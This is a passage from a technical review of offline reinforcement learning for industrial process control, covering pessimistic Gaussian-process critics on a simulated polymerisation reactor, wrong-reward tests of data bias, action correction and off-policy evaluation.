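The critic is a Gaussian process, a type of regression that gives a standard deviation σ with every prediction μ. Near logged data, μ follows the data and σ is small. Far from the data, μ approaches the average return in the training set and σ rises to a large constant. At one logged state six hours into a start-up, the penalty κσ with κ = 3 ranged from 32 to 1,411 points across the permitted settings and was small near the logged ones.

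If the critic's uncertainty is well calibrated, then with κ = 3 an action's expected return has a 99.87% probability of exceeding μ − 3σ. This holds for one action fixed in advance. The controller compares several hundred candidates at each step and picks the one with the highest score, so the probability for the chosen action is lower.

Chan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on performance relative to the logged controllers. If we ignore the tiny move penalty, the new controller's value falls short of the logged controllers' value by at most the average of 2κσ, divided by 1 − γ. With κ = 3, γ = 0.9 and the paper's median σ of 4.3 on held-out data, the maximum shortfall is about 260 points. This limit is loose, since holding the reactor exactly on target is worth 500 points. It also applies only to the proxy reward, and Chan and colleagues describe it as a heuristic justification,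 not a guarantee.

The two critics used different kernels, the functions that set how quickly a Gaussian process's predictions can change as its inputs change. The Matérn-5/2 kernel allows rougher curves than the squared-exponential kernel, which forces very smooth ones. Both critics explained about 98% of the variation in held-out returns, and each one's 95% intervals contained 94% of those returns. An engineer looking only at these figures would have had no reason to expect the two critics to behave differently.

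### Failures where the critic had no data

Each configuration had 15 simulated start-ups, one for each combination of five separately trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise. Chan and colleagues count a run as failed if its total reward is below 6,000. In the table, "outside the log" means that a state and action lie unusually far from their ten nearest training records.

| Controller | Failed runs | Median reward | Typical coolant move after 20 h (K) | Final temperature offset (K) | Steps outside the log, first 20 h | Steps outside the log, after 20 h |
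|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |
| Tree critic, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 45% | 0% |
| Tree critic with autoencoder | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 35% | 0% |
| Matérn, κ = 0 | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | 0.00 | 83.58 | 80% | 100% |
| Matérn, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 7.5% | 0% |
| Squared-exponential, κ = 0 | 15 of 15 | 4,267 | 5.86 | 1.49 | 80% | 100% |
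| Squared-exponential, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,378 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 48% | 0.6% |

With the Matérn critic and κ = 0, the controller in the failed runs set the coolant to its upper limit of 400 K after a median of 10 hours, and the reactor reached 553 to 568 K. No logged run had used a coolant temperature above 344.4 K, so at 400 K the critic predicted the average return in the training set. The controller chose 400 K because this average was higher than the predictions for familiar settings. With κ = 3, the uncertainty penalty at 400 K is over 1,400 points, so the controller no longer prefers that setting.

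The reward formula correctly gave these runaways hugely negative scores, and a critic trained on records of similar events would have learned to assign low values to the actions that lead to them.

The original HOFLON uses a different critic, a large set of decision trees. A tree divides its inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each, so beyond the logged data it repeats the value from the nearest region. One of the critic's inputs is the accumulated tracking error. In the log, this error often stayed constant during start-up because the old controllers had reached their limits. Under the new controller it kept growing, so it left the logged range early in the run. Without a penalty for unfamiliar actions, 4 of 15 runs failed. In those runs the polymer overshot its target and the reactor peaked at 367 to 375 K.

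HOFLON's safeguard is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each logged state and action and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar combination, so the controller multiplies the error by a weight and subtracts the result from the critic's predicted return. No run failed with this penalty. But at the state that Chan and colleagues examined, the penalty at its published weight varied by only 0.024 points across the permitted settings, while the critic's predictions varied by 247. The penalty probably worked as a tie-breaker, since a tree critic gives many settings exactly the same value.

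That protection is fragile. One run with the autoencoder still peaked at 363.6 K, close to the runaway temperature of about 365 K. Multiplying the weight by 10,000 kept every peak below 356.8 K and lowered the median reward by only 21 points. But when Chan and colleagues added the autoencoder to the squared-exponential critic at κ = 0, all 15 runs ended in runaway. Without the autoencoder, all 15 had failed less dangerously, with the polymer settling near 84 kg per cubic metre.

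The failure count depends on total reward, so it can miss problems that the reward formula leaves out. Two of the Matérn runs at κ = 0 peaked at 374 to 375 K, well above the approximate runaway temperature, but counted as successes. A run that wore out the coolant valves would also count as a success if the reactor stayed near its targets.

### Coolant swings and the missing cost

The squared-exponential critic needed much more pessimism than the Matérn critic. At κ = 0.25, 12 of 15 runs still failed. At κ = 1 the returns were high, but the coolant temperature typically changed by 4.31 K per half-hour step, outside the range that the log covers. This adds up to roughly 690 K over the last 80 hours of a run. At κ = 3 the typical change was 0.02 K, or about 3 K over the same 80 hours.

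Pessimism plausibly suppressed the swings without fixing the flaw in the reward formula that allowed them. The formula had no penalty for moves, so the swings didn't lower the score. At κ = 3, the pessimism penalty kept the controller close to the log, where the old controllers had moved the coolant by only about 0.01 K per step. On this reading, the smoothness came from the old controllers' behavior, and the formula still didn't reward it. If the log had come from operators who constantly adjusted the coolant, the same κ might have allowed constant adjustment.

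This is an inference, since Chan and colleagues did not test it directly by retraining their critics with a move cost in the reward. *Athena-WBC* (2026) made a similar comparison in robotics, training a humanoid robot's controller with and without smoothness penalties in the reward. Removing the penalties increased rapid variation in the actions on 4,309 of 4,319 test clips.

The missing cost can't be the whole explanation, because the Matérn critic learned from the same rewards and moved the coolant by at most 0.04 K per step at every κ from 0.5 to 3. The critic's shape clearly mattered too. At states that the squared-exponential controller visited with κ = 0.5, the best predicted return was 200 to 400 points above the predictions for logged actions. The uncertainty (σ) of that best prediction was about 200, compared with less than 30 for the logged actions. With a difference of about 170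 in σ, κ has to be roughly 1.2 to 2.4 to cancel the lead. But the preferred setting returned to the logged coolant range only for κ between 3 and 5, presumably because other unlogged settings also had high predictions.

The explicit move penalty was also far too weak to stop the swings. A coolant change of 4.31 K is 3.6% of the permitted range, so the penalty is 0.0042 × 0.036², or about five millionths of a point. For the penalty to reach one point, λ₂ would have to be about 185,000 times larger. The HOFLON paper gives λ₂ as 0.04 instead of 0.0042, but that makes no practical difference.

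It seems most likely that extrapolation error led the controller to settings outside the log, and that the resulting swings didn't lower its score because the reward had no penalty for them. A strong enough move penalty would probably have stopped the swings without correcting the critic. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) includes such a penalty in the reward for a simulated office. The reward penalizes each change in fan speed because frequent switching wears out valves and dampers for little short-term gain.

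The temperature offset at κ = 3 is also difficult to attribute to one cause. The squared-exponential controller settled 2.0 K above its set-point and used 1.32 kg of initiator per hour, compared with 1.77 kg for the logged controllers. The new critics lack accumulated errors as inputs, so nothing in the controller steadily corrects a persistent offset. However, the Matérn controller has the same limitation and settled within 0.20 K of its set-point. The offset hardly affected the score because, under the reward formula, a 2 K error lowers the reward by only about 1.3% at each step, or roughly 100 points over the last 80 hours.

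The plant's owners might care much more about the offset. In their action-correction paper, Durkin and colleagues treat operation at 355 K with 90 kg of polymer per cubic metre as a different product grade, with shorter chains and a lower density. A 2 K offset is 40% of the temperature difference between the grades. The lower initiator feed would tend to lengthen the chains, however, so the net effect on the product is unclear. The reward formula has no term for chain length.

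### A procedure for the sweep

To choose κ in the same way, an engineer can first train several critics with different random seeds and run each one in a simulator over a range of values that includes zero. Chan and colleagues tried ten values from 0 to 5 with the squared-exponential critic. The range has to be wide because the results may not improve steadily as κ increases. At κ = 1.5 the swings had stopped, but the median reward was only 8,648 and every typical run stayed outside the log after 20 hours. An engineer who stopped the sweep there might have concluded that more pessimism was harmful.

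The next step is to plot the proxy return against κ alongside quantities that the reward omits or gives little weight. *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* (Domański, 2022) describes two standard indicators of valve wear: valve travel, the total distance the valve moves in either direction, and stroke count, the number of times it reverses. For the reactor, the engineer should also plot the peak temperature, final offsets and initiator use.

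Valve travel matters because ordinary performance scores may not reflect it. In Domański's simulations of standard control loops, measurement noise greatly increased valve travel but had little effect on the mean squared error, the kind of error the reactor's reward also uses. In one loop, filtering out the noise cut valve travel by 70 to 80% while worsening the tracking scores by only 2%.

The same plot should also show the share of steps outside the log. If the proxy return collapses as this share rises, extrapolation error is the likely cause. If the proxy return stays high while valve travel climbs, the reward probably lacks a penalty for valve movement, even if extrapolation error started the movement. A third check is whether the critic ever predicts far more than 500 points for a settled reactor, which is more than the reward formula can give at γ = 0.9.

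The engineer shouldn't choose κ by the highest proxy return. For the Matérn critic, the median return was between 13,464 and 13,523 for every κ from 0.5 to 3. It was lowest at κ = 3, but only 0.4% below the highest. The share of start-up steps outside the log changed much more, falling from 42% at κ = 0.5 to 20% at κ = 2 and 7.5% at κ = 3. In a real plant, most engineers would probably accept the slightly lower return to keep more of the start-up within the log.

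There may be no setting that works well. In some of their simulated tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues found it difficult to tune a penalty on changes in the policy's actions so that it prevented reward exploitation and still allowed a meaningful improvement. A penalty on changes in the visited states and actions led to better performance under the true reward in every task they tested.

Many plants have no simulator for the sweep. The engineer can still calculate the action the controller would choose in logged states at each κ, and measure how far it is from the logged actions and from the previous setting. This check catches a controller that would jump straight to 400 K, but it can miss gradual drift because every test starts from a logged state.

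### How far to trust κ = 3

The value of 3 comes from one simulator. Every run had the same starting condition and plant parameters, and only the measurement noise differed. Chan and colleagues did not test changes in the plant or unexpected disturbances, which are common in real start-ups.

They also chose κ = 3 using the squared-exponential critics on the same three noise sequences as in the reported results, so those results do not independently test that choice. Fifteen runs without a failure are also limited evidence. Even if the runs were independent, a true failure rate of up to 18% would be consistent with them at the 95% confidence level. They were not independent, because each critic appeared in three runs and each noise sequence in five.

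The comparison between kernels has a similar weakness. To save computation, both critics summarise the 20,000 logged rows with a smaller set of representative points. These points stayed fixed at the centres of data clusters in the Matérn critic, but training could move them in the squared-exponential critic. Because the training schedules also differed, Chan and colleagues caution against attributing the difference in behaviour to the kernel alone. An engineer using another critic should repeat the sweep rather than reuse the reported strength of pessimism.

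### HOFLON against implicit Q-learning

Durkin and colleagues compared the original HOFLON with implicit Q-learning, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with high predicted values. Over 100 simulated start-ups, HOFLON averaged 13,044 points and implicit Q-learning 10,583. The logged controllers averaged 10,135. Implicit Q-learning was far more consistent than the logged controllers, with a standard deviation of 86 points compared with 1,561, but tracked the polymer target slightly less well.

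Durkin and colleagues attribute HOFLON's advantage to actions slightly outside the log that the critic rated highly and implicit Q-learning did not choose. Later tests by Chan and colleagues support this, since the original HOFLON spent 35% of its start-up steps outside the log. Those steps increased the proxy reward in this simulator, but they are also where the log has the least evidence about harms that the reward omits.

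HOFLON's lead is weak evidence against implicit Q-learning in general, because the comparison used a version built from decision trees and other versions may do much better. In the action-correction paper, a neural-network version averaged 98.6 on a start-up scale where 0 is the worst logged run and 100 is the best. On a similar scale based on the range of rewards in Chan and colleagues' log, the tree version would score about 73. The two studies differ in their reward formulas, the measurements available to the controller and how it changes the settings, so the gap doesn't show which version is better.

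HOFLON's second test was a simulated paper machine changing from a light grade to a heavy one. HOFLON again earned the highest reward and reduced the errors in ash and moisture content, but the error in basis weight, the paper's mass per square metre, increased modestly. The reward is calculated by dividing each error by that quality's starting value, then squaring the results and adding them up. Ash has to rise from 7 to 17% and basis weight from 64 to 102 grams, so at the start the ash error counts almost six times as much as the basis weight error. This scaling may have contributed to the result. Durkin and colleagues say that the balance should depend on the mill's economics and that they did not tune separate weights for each quality.

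### Input-convex action correction

A different safeguard adjusts the action after the policy has chosen it. Durkin and colleagues trained a second model to predict the sum of the absolute polymer error in kilograms per cubic metre and the absolute temperature error in kelvin. At each step, the controller shifts the policy's proposed action in the direction that lowers this predicted combined error.

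The costs predicted by an ordinary neural network can have many local minima, and the correction could get stuck in one that is not the lowest. An input-convex network restricts some of its weights and activation functions so that, in any given state, the predicted cost is a convex function of the action. Any local minimum is then also the lowest predicted cost for that state.

The convexity restriction makes the model less accurate but more useful for control. On a grade change, the convex model explained 73% of the variation in cost and an ordinary network explained 99%, yet corrections from the convex model reduced the actual cost more consistently. The two models' corrections often changed the coolant temperature in opposite directions. Durkin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network relied mostly on the state and was insensitive to the action.

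In start-ups, the correction lowered implicit Q-learning's average score from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst run's score from 72.7 to 81.1. For a policy that only imitated the log, it raised the average from 41.2 to 66.2. The step size had to be chosen carefully because corrections that were too large caused overshoot and instability.

The second cost formula can also reveal weaknesses in the reward. It gives an offset of 1 K the same weight as one of 1 kg per cubic metre. For the final offsets of Chan and colleagues' controllers at κ = 3, the cost is about 0.6 for the Matérn version and 2.6 for the squared-exponential version, a fourfold difference, while their median rewards differ by only 0.6%. An engineer who calculated both the cost and the reward would notice the 2 K offset.

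The correction does not measure coverage, so it does not keep the adjusted action close to those in the log. Its cost formula also omits coolant moves, so two controllers that track the targets equally well get the same cost even if one swings the coolant temperature by 4 K every half-hour.

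## Testing whether the reward or the data produced the good behaviour

If a controller trained on the reactor log brings every simulated start-up to its targets, the reason may be the reward formula, which scores closeness to the targets. But 96 of the 100 logged start-ups ended well, so almost any controller that stayed close to the logged actions might also do well. The wrong-reward test helps to separate these explanations. An engineer replaces the rewards in the log with zeros, random numbers or their own negatives, then retrains the controller. If its behaviour hardly changes, the reward formula contributed little.

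### The experiments

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) includes an early version of the test, which sets every reward to zero or to the log's average. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports how much of the true reward's advantage was lost on 17 simulated tasks when the rewards carried no information. The loss was 87% in a maze where the logged runs went to random destinations, because the destination that mattered could be learned only from the reward. The loss was at most 1.2% on each of five logs of a hopping robot.

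*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study, with about 16,000 trained agents. It used zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the negatives of the true rewards. The five algorithms were conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, while the Decision Transformer predicts actions from a desired return and has no pessimism setting.

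Half of the 30 main logs came from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot data. The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called halfcheetah. Each had five logs: random, medium (from a partly trained controller), medium-replay (from many controllers), medium-expert and expert. The other 15 came from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer. Li and colleagues trained ten agents for each reported result and scored each agent over 50 runs.

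### Where wrong rewards worked and where they failed

On the hopper's medium log, ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. It scored 94 with zero rewards and 92 with random or negated ones. Plain imitation of the log scored 53, so copying the average logged behaviour cannot explain these scores.

The explanation is how the runs ended. A hopper or walker run stops when the robot falls, and in this log a run's score was almost proportional to its length. A learner that avoids unfamiliar situations tends to keep the robot in states from which logged runs continued. This keeps the robot upright, which is most of what the true reward measures. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct".

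Wrong rewards also did little harm on most expert logs. All five algorithms reached expert level on the walker and halfcheetah expert logs whatever the reward, because nearly every logged action was good. Conservative and implicit Q-learning did worse on the hopper expert log.

The medium-replay logs came from controllers that had behaved in many different ways, so a robot could stay within the data without moving well. On the hopper's medium-replay log, ATAC scored 101 with the true reward, but 66, 77 and 48 with zero, random and negated rewards. The halfcheetah runs all lasted 1,000 steps, so their length did not indicate their quality. On halfcheetah, the algorithms with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, except on the expert log, where imitation was already good.

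### Scores for conservative and implicit Q-learning

The table averages the appendix scores separately over the ten hopper and walker logs and over the five halfcheetah logs. The "falls removed" column uses the true reward but leaves out the final row of each run that ended in a fall. Li and colleagues also removed these rows for every wrong-reward test.

| Logs and method | True reward | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
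|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and walker, ATAC | 80 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| Hopper and walker, implicit Q-learning | 71 | 33 | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| Hopper and walker, conservative Q-learning | 73 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 40 |
| Halfcheetah, ATAC | 57 | n/a | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Halfcheetah, implicit Q-learning | 61 | n/a | 45 | 49 | 36 |
| Halfcheetah, conservative Q-learning | 61 | n/a | 51 | 48 | 41 |

Plain imitation averaged 55 on the hopper and walker logs and 48 on the halfcheetah logs.

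The effect of changing the reward varied widely between logs, which the averages do not show. On the hopper's medium log, implicit Q-learning scored 57 with the true reward and 53, 59 and 63 with zero, random and negated rewards. On the hopper's medium-replay log, its score fell from 61 with the true reward to 17, 2 and 4 with the same three replacements. Conservative Q-learning scored 108 on the walker's expert log with every reward, but on the walker's medium log its score fell from 81 to 2, 1 and 15.

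Removing the falls from the data, rather than changing the reward, may explain why conservative Q-learning's score dropped from 73 to 22. With the true reward and the same rows removed, it averaged only 21. Implicit Q-learning averaged 33 in that condition, lower than its averages with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that training became unstable when the data no longer marked where runs ended. The hopper and walker scores are therefore weak evidence of how much these two algorithms rely on the reward.

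The halfcheetah comparison is cleaner because those runs never end early. With the true reward, implicit Q-learning scored 12 to 25 points higher and conservative Q-learning 10 to 20 points higher. Without it, their average scores ranged from 12 points below imitation to 3 points above.

Li and colleagues also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each reward, using the true score in the simulator. On the hopper's medium log, for example, conservative Q-learning used α = 1 with the true reward and α = 10 with each of the wrong ones. The wrong-reward results are close to a best case, because an engineer who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose α this way.

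On Meta-World, implicit Q-learning completed an average of 69% of attempts with the true reward, 70% with zero rewards and 56% with negated rewards. Conservative Q-learning completed 48% with the true reward and 42 to 43% with the wrong ones. Imitation completed 71%, doing at least as well as either method with the true reward, so these tasks are poorly suited to measuring how much a reward helps.

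### Why staying within the log can be enough

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem. It maximises the discounted sum of logged rewards, subject to

expected discounted sum of c(s, a) ≤ 0,

where c is 1 for a state and action missing from the log and 0 otherwise. Because c is never negative, the policy can satisfy the constraint only by never leaving the log. The constraint applies to the whole future, so an action may be in the log and still violate it by leading to an unfamiliar state an hour later.

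The proof depends on a property called admissibility. An admissible learner does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the logged rewards and takes values as low as −R elsewhere. One such function, the logged reward minus λc, subtracts λ for each step outside the log. If λ is large enough, a policy can't gain by leaving the log. Stronger pessimism allows a larger R, and therefore a larger λ.

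The constraint leaves a smaller set of policies, and the log has a positive data bias if nearly all the policies that a wrong reward would select from this set are good. More exactly, a log is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of reward formulas if every near-solution of the constrained problem, under every formula in the set, has a true return at most about ε below that of the best policy. The log's bias therefore depends on which reward errors the engineer considers.

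In an invented example, only three policies can stay within a log, and their true returns are 100, 97 and 95. Even the worst reward formula can lead to a true return only 5 below the best available. If added runs let a fourth policy, with a true return of 40, stay within the log, a formula that favours it leads to a return 60 below the best. The three better policies are still available, but the true return now depends much more on the reward formula.

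The main theorem combines the two parts to show that, with enough data and pessimism, the learned policy's shortfall approaches ε and the policy is unlikely to enter states outside the log. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data has a positive bias. The theorem also assumes that the log contains every state and action the best policy would visit. A plant log may well violate this assumption, especially if the project aims to find something better than the operators' usual practice.

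A log from the best policy has a positive bias for any reward. So does a log in which every full-length run is close to optimal, even if most runs were poor and stopped early.

### Which algorithms the proofs cover

The main text lists eight algorithms, or closely related pairs, as admissible: ATAC, PSPI, VI-LCB, PPI/PQI, ARMOR, MOPO, MOReL and CPPO. VI-LCB is the count-based method of Rashidinejad and colleagues. Conservative and implicit Q-learning are not on the list, but Li and colleagues say it is incomplete, so the omission does not show that either algorithm is inadmissible. Still, the theorem can't be cited as a guarantee for them.

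The proofs also assume that the states and actions form a finite table and that a policy that stays within the log is easy to find. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on sensor readings.

Test run lengths give some evidence about the two uncovered algorithms, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. On the walker's medium log with zero rewards, ATAC kept the robot upright for an average of 1,000 steps, the maximum. Implicit Q-learning averaged 831 steps and conservative Q-learning 105, compared with 840 in the log. Removing the falls may have hurt both, but neither showed a dependable tendency to survive in these runs.

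Implicit Q-learning does well with zero rewards for a simpler reason. If every reward is zero, the correct Q and V are zero too, and every imitation weight is exp(0) = 1, so the algorithm becomes plain imitation. With zero rewards, it scored 53.1 on the hopper medium log, compared with 53.3 for imitation, and both scored 92.9 on the halfcheetah expert log. Imitation favours logged actions but doesn't account for whether they lead to states outside the log.

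### Estimating the bias

Li and colleagues turn the wrong-reward test into a score for the log:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0).

J* is an estimate of the best possible true return, and the other terms are the true returns of the policies trained on each wrong reward. The score is close to 1 if at least one wrong reward gives a return near zero, and infinite if all three give returns of at least J*.

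The estimated bias depends on the algorithm as well as the log. If J* is 100, ATAC's worst wrong-reward score of 91.5 on the hopper's medium log gives an estimate of about 12, while conservative Q-learning's worst score of 36.9 on the same log gives 1.6. An engineer should therefore calculate the estimate with the algorithm that will run the plant.

On a plant, the more serious difficulty is that each J is a return under the true reward, which is not fully known. Without a simulator, measuring J would also require running the equipment with a controller trained on negated rewards. An engineer can still compare the actions the policies propose in logged states. This shows whether the reward changed the controller, but not whether the change was an improvement.

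### Robustness or a missing test of the reward

Li and colleagues see their results mainly as good news, because a user who cannot write an accurate reward might instead collect data in which only good behaviour can continue. They also tested a simple safety method on 16 simulated navigation and pushing tasks. They deleted every row with a recorded safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC's cost stayed within the limit on 9 tasks. The best specialised safe-learning method for each task stayed within it on 7, although it was given the full data and the cost limit. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit.

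Something similar could work in a plant for hazards that the historian records, such as a temperature above its limit. An engineer could delete the rows that violate the limit and rely on pessimism to make the controller less likely to exceed it. This would not work for valve wear if no column records it, because the engineer would not know which rows to delete.

If a controller would also have behaved well when trained with negated rewards, its good behaviour is not evidence that the reward formula is right. Li and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, where a high score may come from the data rather than the algorithm's ability to maximise return. They recommend training with wrong rewards as well as true ones to separate the two effects.

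They also warn that more diverse data can make a learner more sensitive to an imperfect reward, which goes against the usual advice to collect data that is as varied as possible. Their warning suggests that a reward formula that looked harmless on last year's log could cause trouble after a year of deliberate experimentation.

The bias can also be harmful. If operators always ran a pump too hard, every policy that stays within the log will also run it too hard, even with a perfect reward. Li and colleagues caution that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily remove such a bias.

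The earlier example of two coolant settings shows what the test can and cannot detect. Setting A is correctly scored at 10, while the rarer setting B is scored at 11 but is worth only 8. The table gives the true reward each method would obtain.

| Reward used in training | Conservative, α = 0.1 | Conservative, α = 0.5 | Implicit, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 8 (chooses B) | 10 (chooses A) | 9.55 (22% B) |
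| Zero | 10 (chooses A) | 10 (chooses A) | 9.81 (9.5% B) |
| Negated proxy | 10 (chooses A) | 10 (chooses A) | 9.93 (3.7% B) |

At α = 0.5, conservative Q-learning chooses A every time, so the data decided the outcome, although the formula is still flawed. At α = 0.1, the choice changes with the reward, so the formula matters. The proxy reward produces the worst result in the table, so sensitivity to the reward is desirable only if the reward is right. An engineer who saw only the proxy scores would think the formula had helped.

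### Later studies

Researchers now treat the effect as a known problem with the D4RL logs. To avoid it, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses robot data mainly from another collection, which was designed for exploration.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) is a partial replication. Zhou and Biyik trained implicit Q-learning on 12 D4RL tasks using rewards from models learned from comparisons between pairs of runs, with true rewards and zero rewards as reference points. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted the preferences, yet the resulting policies performed similarly. Zhou and Biyik note that other work has found the same weak link between reward model quality and policy quality. They did not test random or negated rewards.

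No one appears to have published a wrong-reward test on an industrial plant's log, which is surprising because the retraining needs no new data or access to the plant.

### Trips, steady operation and the cutting of episodes

Li and colleagues tested only simulated robots, so applying their results to plants takes some inference. The closest parallel to a robot's fall is a trip, an automatic emergency shutdown. If bad operation causes trips and each trip ends a run, longer runs will tend to be better operated. A learner that is pessimistic about situations outside the log would then have an incentive to avoid the conditions that precede trips, even if the reward formula doesn't account for them.

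This would help only with harms that end a run early. A worn valve that the maintenance crew replaces at the next planned stop doesn't shorten any run, so a controller could wear out valves indefinitely and stay within the logged data. The harms that engineers most often omit from a reward are slow ones like this.

Continuous steady operation may create no length bias. A cooling plant that runs all year resembles halfcheetah more than hopper, because good and bad control both last until the end of the record. The reactor log is similar, since all 100 start-ups ran for 100 hours, including the four that failed. The log may still have the kind of bias found in expert data, because most of its controllers did the job well and moved the coolant very little.

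The engineer can create or remove a length bias when cutting the log into episodes. Suppose a furnace trips after 60 days, restarts, and trips again 90 days later. If the engineer cuts the log only at trips, this gives two long episodes. If the engineer ends an episode every midnight, as the digester study did, nearly all the episodes last 24 hours. A trip on Thursday then doesn't lower the value the learner assigns to the action on Monday that caused it.

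Marking the trip as the end of an episode can also teach the learner to cause trips. Many learning programs assign zero value to everything after an episode ends. BCOOLER's reward was the negative of energy use, so every step of normal operation scored below zero. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100, while a trip that ends the episode is worth about 0. The learned policy would therefore choose the trip, and pessimism would not prevent this if the log contained enough trips. Similarly, Li and colleagues removed the robots' falls because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. A plant engineer could instead keep the trips and give them a penalty that reflects their full harm, which would avoid the training problems that followed the removal.

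Batch processes have the opposite problem, because a good batch may finish early. If a good batch takes six hours and a troubled one takes nine, a preference for long runs favours the troubled batch. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues dealt with this by marking success as a state in which the robot could remain forever, so that successful runs counted as the longest. Without that marker, every run would have lasted 500 steps and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

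### A crossed simulator test

The wrong-reward test shows whether the reward affects a controller on one log. To find out whether pessimism limits reward exploitation or hides it, an engineer has to vary the reward, the log and the pessimism together. This requires a simulator with a known true reward, such as the polymerisation reactor.

The complete reward could be Chan and colleagues' formula minus 5 points for each kelvin of change in the coolant setting. One of their controllers changed the setting by 4.31 K every half-hour, which would lose it about 22 of the 50 points available per step. The incomplete reward would be their original formula, without this penalty. The test would also include zero, random and negated rewards.

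The narrow log could be the existing 100 start-ups. For the wide log, the engineer would replace half of these with start-ups in which the coolant moves by several kelvin at a time, keeping the total at 100 so that any difference comes from coverage, not the amount of data. The wide log has to include the behaviour that the incomplete reward overrates. If it varied only the initiator feed, a controller that still ignored coolant swings might look safe because the log had none.

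The engineer then needs to train on each combination of reward and log at several strengths of pessimism, including a very weak one. This means repeating the κ sweep for Chan and colleagues' controller, varying α for conservative Q-learning, and varying β and τ for implicit Q-learning. With five rewards, two logs, five strengths and ten random seeds, the test takes 500 training runs per algorithm. The engineer should report the results for every strength instead of picking the best one by its true score, because that score would not be available at a real plant.

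The main measurement is the difference in true return between controllers trained on the complete and incomplete rewards, with the same log and the same pessimism. The comparison has to be within each log because a wider log may improve both controllers. A second comparison, between controllers trained on the complete reward and on zero rewards, shows whether the reward still affects the controller at all.

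| Gap on the narrow log | Gap on the wide log | Complete reward clearly beats zero rewards on both logs? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Yes | Pessimism limits exploitation |
| Small | Large | Yes or no | The narrow log hid the flaw |
| Small | Small | No | Hidden, because on at least one log the reward had little influence |
| Large | Small or large | Yes or no | Exploitation is already visible |

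Suppose training with the complete reward produces a true return of 13,000 on both logs, and training with zero rewards produces 11,000. If the incomplete reward produces 12,900 on the narrow log and 12,800 on the wide one, pessimism has limited the damage while leaving the controller able to improve. If it produces 12,900 on the narrow log but only 9,000 on the wide one, the good result on the narrow log depended on that log having no coolant swings. If all three rewards produce about 11,000 on both logs, the controller is close to imitation, and the experiment has not tested the reward.

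The result could differ with the strength of pessimism, so the engineer should look for a range of strengths that meets the conditions in the first row. A single success among five strengths could easily be noise. In the two-setting example, conservative Q-learning at α = 0.5 rejected the overrated setting only while it was rare in the log, which gives some reason to expect the result in the second row.

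Researchers without a plant simulator could run a rougher version of this test on existing robot logs. The halfcheetah reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared motor torque, so dropping the torque term imitates a reward that omits a penalty for actuator use. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a second collection, NeoRL, which has nearly identical robots but narrower coverage because more deterministic controllers produced its data. The two collections could supply the narrow and wide logs, although their controllers may also differ in skill.

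## Scoring the controller before and during a plant trial

The crossed test needs a simulator with a known true reward, which most plants don't have. An engineer at such a plant has many trained controllers that differ in algorithm, strength of pessimism and random seed, and may get to try one or two of them on the equipment. Off-policy evaluation can narrow the choice by using data from one policy to estimate the return of another, but engineers normally run it with the same reward formula they used to train the controllers.

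### Two ways to score a policy from old data

Importance sampling reweights the logged runs. Bloor and colleagues give the basic estimate as the average over all runs of

return of the run × product over its steps of π(a|s)/π_β(a|s),

where π is the new policy and π_β the behaviour policy. Runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce count for more.

The earlier log has 900 records of setting A, correctly scored at 10, and 95 of setting B, scored at 11 but worth only 8. For a new policy that uses each setting half the time, the evaluation gives each record of A a weight of 0.55 and each record of B a weight of 5.2. The estimate is 10.5, compared with the log's average of 10.1, so the new policy appears to gain 0.4. Its true reward is 9, which is 0.8 below the operators' true average, even though the evaluation made no statistical mistake.

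The ratios multiply in longer runs. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of the reactor's 200 decisions, the run gets a weight of about 190 million and far outweighs the others. The problem is worse in plants because most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state. If the new policy chooses a different action, the ratio is zero, so one disagreement in 200 decisions removes the whole run from the estimate. Bloor and colleagues also warn that old data misleads once equipment has degraded or operations have changed.

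Fitted Q evaluation avoids the ratios by training a critic for the candidate policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) gives its target as

r + γQ(s', π(s')),

which uses the candidate's own next action where Q-learning takes a maximum. The score is the critic's average value over a set of states, often the starting ones. This works on a log from a fixed controller, but π(s') may be an unlogged action, and then the critic extrapolates. The maximum also returns by another route. An engineer who scores 200 controllers and picks the highest score will tend to pick one that the evaluation overrates.

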